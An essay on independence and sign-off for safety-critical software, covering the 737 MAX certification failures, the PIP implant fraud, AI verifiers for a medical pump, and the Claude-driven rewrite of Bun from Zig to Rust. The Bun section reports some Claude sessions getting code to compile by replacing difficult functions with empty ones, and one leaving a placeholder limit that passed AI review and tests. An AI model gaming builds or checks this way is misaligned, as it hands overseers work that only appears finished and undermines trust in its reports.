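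In June 2016 a delegate raised concerns after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot. Colleagues at Boeing, particularly test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the delegate didn't report them to the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that it wasn't, although the pilot might end up fighting the system.

FAA staff involved in flight tests had been told about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certification had not, according to a Courthouse News report on a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing also failed to submit certification documents about the increase in MCAS's power. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

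On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX set off MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

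### What independence would have caught

MCAS reacted to false readings much as Boeing had designed it to, and the investigations don't attribute the crashes to code that departed from its detailed requirements. Neither proving that the code met those requirements nor independently writing several versions of it to meet them would have prevented either crash.

Boeing's own documents included a broader requirement that MCAS must not interfere with the pilot's control or with recovery from a dive. As with Ana's thrust reversers, checking MCAS against it could have exposed a fault that checks against the detailed requirements missed, but only if somebody had fed the system false sensor readings.

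| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds | Specification, with support from FAA guidance | Tests with ordinary airline pilots |
| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly | Specification | A new failure analysis after the 2016 redesign |
| The FAA's certification engineers didn't learn of the redesign | Communication | A duty to report every change in what a system does |
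| Delegates didn't take their doubts to the FAA | Independence | Protected, direct contact with the FAA |

More independence might not have corrected the first mistake. The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance, and an FAA engineer with no connection to Boeing might have applied the same guidance. It was written for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the panel could find no studies that supported it. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer to react, even to events they expected. Indonesia's accident investigators wrote in their final report on the Lion Air crash that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

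The case that independence failed is strongest on whether delegates could freely raise doubts. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave the committee, 39% of the delegates who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The true shares could be higher or lower, because delegates who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond, or more afraid to. But the panel also found signs of undue pressure, and described procedures that would have discouraged delegates from raising concerns even without it. A delegate with a concern first had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's unit. Delegates could contact the FAA directly only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to send the unit a summary.

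Boeing's delegates therefore had little of the managerial independence that NASA's analysts have, and most would not count as an independent organisation under IEC 61508. The FAA's own staff also had limited independence. The committee describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, for instance over lightning protection on the 787.

The panel believed that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. If the agency's technical staff had known all the details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis of MCAS's unusual use of the stabiliser. The panel made this judgement after the crashes, but it is plausible because Boeing's own staff had already asked some of the right questions.

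The DOT Office of Inspector General found in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But it also found that Boeing's delegates were not adequately independent, and that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Checking only whether the process had been followed would not have revealed either problem.

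### What has changed since

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail, and to report later changes to that information. Before the FAA delegates findings about a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA must also approve the individual employees who act for it at a company like Boeing, and can fine supervisors who interfere with them.

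The first two rules address the specification and what the regulator knows about it. The others address the delegates' independence, but the manufacturer still pays them. In 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to retaliate against delegates, but that managers could still do so through pay and layoff rankings.

The FAA also required changes to the aircraft before the MAX could fly again. FAA (2021) lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues that Boeing had to resolve. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle rises too far. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced part of this review, the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

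Leaders of the House Transportation Committee (2021) pressed the FAA to implement the act without delay, but progress was uneven. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 recommendations about the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production and reported that the agency still had trouble handling allegations of undue pressure. The Inspector General lists two of the 14 recommendations from its 2021 audit as open, including one to update the rule that let Boeing certify the MAX as a change to a 1967 design.

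In 2026, Boeing employees still make findings about Boeing aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but the delegation is narrower than it was before the crashes. The FAA took back the final approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and of each new 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorisation until 2028, and that September it began letting Boeing approve some individual aircraft again, in alternate weeks.

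### Breast implants and announced visits

European regulators used a different arrangement for medical devices. The manufacturer of a high-risk device chose a government-approved private certifier and paid it to assess the device. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its breast implants.

PIP's documents specified medical-grade silicone, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV, the certifier, made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced each one in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. TÜV examined PIP's quality system but never inspected its business records or tested an implant. French health inspectors discovered the gel in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. A French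 court later convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

PIP deceived TÜV, which was a separate company with its own managers. Nobody has shown that PIP pressured TÜV to approve something TÜV knew to be unsafe. PIP's implants also departed from an acceptable specification, whereas the 737 MAX largely matched a detailed specification that was itself dangerous.

Again, the maker paid for the check and controlled what the checker saw. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. A new EU regulation the same year required unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of samples.

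### When a developer's own AI does the checking

Suppose that a pump maker uses one AI system to write the dose function and another to verify it, and gives the regulator the verifier's report. The table compares this arrangement with the two cases above:

| Question | Boeing's delegates | PIP's certifier | The pump maker's AI verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Boeing | PIP | The pump maker, which also writes the instructions |
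| Who knows more? | Boeing | PIP | The pump maker, except perhaps about how the model works |
| Who can be overruled? | The delegate, by colleagues or managers | The certifier could refuse a certificate, but only because of what it saw | The verifier, by anyone who can ignore its report or run it again |
| Who reports a change? | Boeing | PIP | The pump maker, and the model's supplier if the model changes |

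With an AI verifier, the pressure takes another form. If it rejects a faulty change 80% of the time and a manager runs it five times, the chance that at least one run approves the change is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

assuming that the runs are independent. The manager could then submit only the approval. A Boeing manager couldn't easily have replaced a stubborn delegate five times in an afternoon. The regulator should therefore ask for a record of every run, which the verifier's operator can keep automatically.

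The developer's knowledge advantage is greatest when an AI company uses its own model to verify code for its own systems. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Whether such evaluators would be more like NASA's analysts or Boeing's delegates depends on the answers to the same four questions.

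The MAX shows why software needs a new safety review when its use changes. Boeing took software it had designed for one situation and used it in another without properly revisiting the safety analysis. Similarly, suppose the pump maker designs its dose function for adults, and the verifier approves it. A year later the company sells the pump to children's hospitals without changing the code or the 10 mg limit. A verifier that compares the code with the specification will approve it again, although the same 10 mg could now harm a child. A rule that triggers a review only when the code changes would miss the change of patients.

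The analogy is weaker for evidence, because an outsider can rerun much of what an AI verifier produces. A regulator with the pump's code, specification and proof can run the proof checker and any counterexamples itself, whoever paid for the verification. Much of the MAX evidence was harder to reproduce. Congressional staff needed 18 months and an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others to establish what Boeing's delegates had known and whom they had told.

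Rerunning evidence helps only if it concerns the product on sale. PIP showed its certifier acceptable paperwork for implants it wasn't making, and a pump maker could likewise send the regulator one program and install another. The regulator can detect this by taking a pump from a hospital and comparing its software with the submitted copy. The comparison is exact and, unlike testing silicone, doesn't require a laboratory.

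Who chooses the test inputs also matters. Rerunning Boeing's own software tests would mostly have confirmed Boeing's results. An outsider with a simulator and permission to try anything could have given MCAS a false sensor reading and watched it push the nose down repeatedly. A regulator that lets a developer's AI do most of the checking should keep the right to add its own tests.

Another difference is that an AI verifier has no official authority. The FAA relied on delegates' findings as if its own engineers had made them, but a regulator can treat an AI's report as one more document from the manufacturer. A biased report then misleads the regulator only to the extent that the regulator skips its own checks. With 45 people overseeing 1,500, the regulator will be strongly tempted to skip them, and AI will probably increase that temptation by increasing the amount of software that needs approval.

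Rerunnable tests and proofs would let a small office check much more code, but they can't verify every claim in a safety case, such as how long a tired pilot takes to recognise an unfamiliar fault or whether a nurse will notice an alarm. Such assumptions are often outside the code, and Boeing recorded important ones in internal documents that the FAA didn't receive. A pump maker that submits its code and proofs should also have to submit its assumptions about nurses and patients, so that somebody outside the company can question them.

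## Who signs when no person wrote the code

Even if the pump maker submits its assumptions along with its code and proofs, somebody in the company still has to sign off on the release. When Omar, the engineer responsible for the dose function, signs for a new version of the pump's software, he claims to know what he is releasing, to have checked it as carefully as a competent engineer would, to have the authority to release it, and to accept liability if it is wrong. There was little need to separate these claims when the signer had written the code or supervised the people who did.

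### The four claims in existing practice

US states license professional engineers, who put a personal seal on documents such as bridge drawings. An engineer may seal only work done under their *responsible charge*, which the licensing boards' model law defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers adds that engineers in responsible charge must be able to answer questions from equally qualified engineers about design decisions. Reading the drawings after somebody else has finished them isn't enough, so a seal involves knowledge and care as well as liability.

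In 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. A change to the steel rods that held them up had doubled the load on some of the connections, and the engineering firm had approved the change without calculating its effect. Missouri revoked the licence of the engineer who had sealed the drawings, even though he had left the checking to a colleague. The colleague also lost his licence.

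An FAA designee makes a narrower claim by signing a form that lists documents and the paragraphs of the regulations they comply with. Designees may sign only in the technical fields the FAA has authorised, so a structures specialist can't make a finding about software.

NASA divides sign-off among several people. Its technical authorities are senior engineers and safety officials whose funding and chain of command are separate from the projects they oversee. Before a project can fly with a remaining risk to human life, the technical authority must agree on the technical merits, the safety organisation must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people who will bear the risk must consent, and the project's manager must formally accept the risk.

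Knowledge was often the weakest of the four claims even before AI wrote code. The Boeing chief engineer who approved the MCAS redesign didn't know that the system relied on a single sensor. He could have found out by asking others at Boeing who did know, but when an agent has written the code, there may be nobody to ask.

### One engineer and a million lines

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the change added 1,009,272 lines. Up to 64 Claude sessions ran at once, and the translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner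 thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Nobody could have read all of the new code in that time. Reading a million lines in 11 days would take 64 lines a minute, day and night. Even at 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year.

Sumner focused on the process that produced the code. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each piece, one session wrote the code, two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and assumed it was wrong. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, some sessions got the program to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and some wrote long comments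 to explain their workarounds. He told the reviewing sessions to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

He also read a lot of the new code alongside the old. He merged the change once Bun's existing test suite passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks.

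Sumner had clear authority, since he ran the project and could have abandoned the experiment at any point. He also took a good deal of care, but his knowledge was limited to the old program, the rules for translating it and the parts of the new code he had read.

The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, all since fixed. In one case, a session set a block of memory to hold 64 entries, where the original usually held 2,048, and left a comment calling the number a placeholder. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. A careful reader would probably have questioned that line, but it passed two reviewing sessions and the entire test suite.

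Nineteen regressions is a small number for a change of this size, and Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. However, he works for the company that sells Claude, and he can count only the regressions that somebody has found. About 4% of the code was still in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler relaxes some of its checks on memory. When he wrote his account in July, Bun had not published a numbered release of the Rust version, although Anthropic had been shipping it inside Claude Code since 17 June. The software developer Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code included the Rust version by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy.

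The case is also unusually favourable because it was a translation. The old program defined correct behaviour, and its tests didn't depend on the language the program was written in. Anthropic reports that individual developers migrated ten code packages in a month using similar methods, but those were translations too. A company that writes software for a new pump has no old program to compare it with.

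### Review when output doubles

Ordinary software companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and by then it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels.

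| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

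These percentages understate the change in what people had to sign for. If the shares and the totals start from the same months, the company had about two thirds more pull requests with a written human comment than before, because it had more reviewers, but roughly nine times as many that no person had reviewed.

Reviewers fell behind because developers began producing more and longer pull requests. Suppose one engineer signs for the work of ten developers and needs 20 minutes to understand each pull request. The developers used to produce about ten a day, which would take the engineer a little over three hours to review. They now produce 21, which would take seven hours. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. An engineer who has other work will start approving changes without understanding them.

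Less review didn't lead to an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change was slightly lower by the end, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. This may mean that automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or that people hadn't been catching much. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages, hard-to-maintain code and defects that nobody has noticed. Among developers who used AI as much as the company did by the end, bug fixes grew 2.6-fold and pull requests overall 1.8-fold. It isn't clear from the data whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

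The study covered one company that had no limit on spending for AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them. He and colleagues therefore treat the gains in output as an upper bound. But the pressure on reviewers may be similar elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period, and the median gap in review rates between those and AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears if each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors cause it. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of code.

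Both studies suggest that people do less to review each change when there are too many, and that this matters more than whether an AI system wrote the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they attracted slightly more comments.

### What the signer should answer for

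One view is that signers must be able to explain the code. LLVM, a widely used compiler project, requires contributors to read everything a model generates before asking others to review it, and expects them to be able to answer questions about it. This standard is close to responsible charge. It worked well enough when people could write code only as fast as they could type, but Sumner couldn't have met it for all of Bun.

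Sion and April argue that people should instead answer for the specification and the evidence. Before coding starts, a person approves a list of claims about the program that need evidence before release. A verifier separate from the builder gathers that evidence, and the person later reads a report on each requirement instead of the code. The list grows with the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code. Their example report recommends blocking a payment system because a customer who retried after a delay paid twice. It also lists an untested case, in which several copies of the system handle retries at once. They leave out an overall score because there is no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number.

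This fits what Sumner did better than the first view does, and it gives the signer a manageable amount to read. But it is still a proposal. Sion and April's experiment measured how many faults AI verifiers found and produced none of these lists or reports, so nobody yet knows whether people make better release decisions with them. A signer who doesn't read the code also relies entirely on the list being complete. A million checks didn't reveal the stand-in value in Bun, because none needed more than 270,272 file names.

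The strictest view is that nobody should sign for code that no one understands, which in practice means keeping AI systems away from some kinds of code. The US Department of Defense's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation* comes close to this view, but for a different reason. It advises against using generative AI to write safety-critical or mission-critical software because such software needs formal methods and certified procedures. AI may still help review the documents and code that people write.

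Banning AI-written code from the pump would be excessive. The dose function is short enough for Omar to read, question and explain, whoever wrote it. He couldn't understand it if an agent rewrote it every afternoon, or if the pump had 50,000 lines that could all affect the dose. A manufacturer can prevent both by keeping the safety-critical part small, separating it from the rest of the software and limiting how often it changes. Omar could then explain the critical part and rely on evidence for the rest, such as the code that draws the menus.

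His sign-off could also follow the designee's form and list what he had checked. He might write that he had compared the formal limit with the prose, run the proof checker on the code in the pump, and had a clinician confirm the meaning of "any hour". He could add that he hadn't read the proof. An accident investigator would then know what he had claimed, which a bare approval in a code-hosting service doesn't show.

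### Current rules on AI-written contributions

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has had a formal sign-off since 2004. Every contributor adds a line to each change to certify that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The line does not certify that they understand the code. The kernel's rules on AI assistants forbid agents to add this line, because only a person can make the legal certification. The rules also require the person who submits the change to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and ask for a separate line naming the model that helped.

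QEMU, a project that simulates computer hardware, drew a different conclusion from the same certificate. In 2025 it decided to refuse AI-generated contributions because it was unclear whether contributors could truthfully certify where the code had come from. This concern is about the code's origin, not its safety, so it would apply even to code that the contributor understood perfectly.

The Department of Defense's guidance requires human review of AI-assisted code and advises teams to treat the code as they would a junior developer's work. It also instructs them to record the prompt, the model and the output version with each change. It lists unclear accountability as a risk, but leaves each team to decide who is accountable for the code it commits. The guidance doesn't cover fully autonomous agents, and it is marked as a draft not yet for distribution, so its official status is uncertain.

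Licensing boards regulate the engineer who seals a document, whatever software helped to produce it. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which advises engineers but doesn't license them, has applied this principle to AI. In its hypothetical case, an engineer used an AI drafting tool, gave the drawings only a cursory check and sealed them, although they lacked required safety features. The board accepted the use of the tool but found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge.

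These rules rarely apply to software. Most US states let a manufacturer's employees design its products without a licence, and the national licensing body dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because so few people took it. Omar's sign-off on the pump is therefore probably a company procedure, and he could lose his job over it but not a licence.

Nearly all these rules name a responsible person, and several require that person to review the code, but none limits how much code one person may sign for. A kernel contributor who submits 50 AI-written changes a day has the same formal duty for each as one who submits a single change a week. The rules therefore establish who has authority and who is liable much better than they ensure that the signer understands the code.

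### When AI also writes the safety argument

A signer who relies on evidence needs a reason to think the evidence is sufficient. In safety-critical industries, that reason is often an assurance case, which can exceed 500 pages for an air traffic control system. Manufacturers may want a language model to write the assurance case.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for evidence that these uses work. They found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed that models write arguments or parts of them, and six that models look for *defeaters*, which are reasons an argument might fail. Only eight of the 14 described any study of whether the method was effective.

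Some of those studies tested models on the notation of assurance cases, but the answers are in manuals available online. Others tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and its developers reported that it had completely identified more than half. Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples in such tests were published before the models' training ended, so a model may have been repeating its training data. The examples were also small and academic, and left out most of what a real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that the method works for full safety arguments in any field.

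They also described a Google search about safety cases for PES (programmable electronic systems) that produced a fluent but mistaken AI summary. The summary expanded PES as personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves.

Models have improved considerably since their survey, and that mistake is less likely now, but their argument about supervision doesn't depend on how good the model is. Checking an argument that a model wrote is a different task from writing one, and nobody knows how well people do it. They think the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking, and that automation could make it harder to do and easier to skip. They suggest comparing models with cheaper aids as well as with unaided people. If a model is useful because it has learned common patterns of failure, engineers might do as well with a checklist of those patterns.

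Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, is more open to using AI. He expects that engineers must justify using it for now, but will later have to justify not using it. He also distinguishes between people who produce good assurance cases despite struggling and people who produce good ones because they struggle. That distinction matters for sign-off. If Omar has to argue in his own words that 10 mg an hour is safe, he will eventually have to write down for which patients, and may notice that the specification ignores weight. If an agent writes ten polished pages for him, he may find nothing to object to.

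It is safer for Omar to write the argument and ask a model to attack it. If the model replies "this limit could harm a 15 kg child", a clinician can check that specific claim, much like a counterexample from an AI verifier. If the model finds nothing, he has lost little, as long as he doesn't treat that as evidence that the argument is sound. Graydon and Lehman would still want to know whether such objections add anything to the hazard analysis that engineers already do.

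### A signature without control

The most serious objection to requiring a signature is that it may only determine in advance who gets blamed. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which early accounts largely blamed the operators. A light on their control panel had led them to think a valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

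The reviewers in the 802-developer study could easily end up in this position. The company doubled their workload while counting merged pull requests as success. If one of their silent approvals had let through a serious fault, the record would have shown the reviewer's name but not the decision to let output grow faster than the number of reviewers. Sumner was in a much stronger position because he controlled the process and could refuse to merge.

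Liability can also give the signer some control. An engineer who could lose a licence has a good reason to refuse an unsafe drawing. The client can't legally proceed without a seal, and any other engineer who provides one takes the same risk. This argument is good for bridges but weaker for the pump, because if Omar refuses, his manager can ask a colleague to approve the release that afternoon. The manufacturer would need rules that only another signer with the same access to the evidence can overrule him and that his refusal stays on the record.

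Another reply is that the company should bear the liability, as the FDA already expects of device manufacturers. An injured patient can then seek compensation without proving which employee was at fault, and the cost falls on the organisation that decides how much code to produce and how many people to employ. But if no individual faces consequences, each person who handles the release may assume that somebody else has examined it.

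Signers could instead answer only for what they control, which would remove most of the unfairness. But then each signer might cover a small part and nobody the whole, as when Boeing's delegates, engineers and managers each knew something different about MCAS. NASA's procedure addresses this by requiring one manager to formally accept the remaining risk after the specialists have given their separate judgements.

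The pump maker could copy that arrangement. A clinician would sign for the 10 mg limit and the patients it applies to, and Omar would sign for the evidence that the software enforces it. The executive who sets the release date and the number of reviewers would sign for the release, with an attached list of everything nobody had checked or understood.
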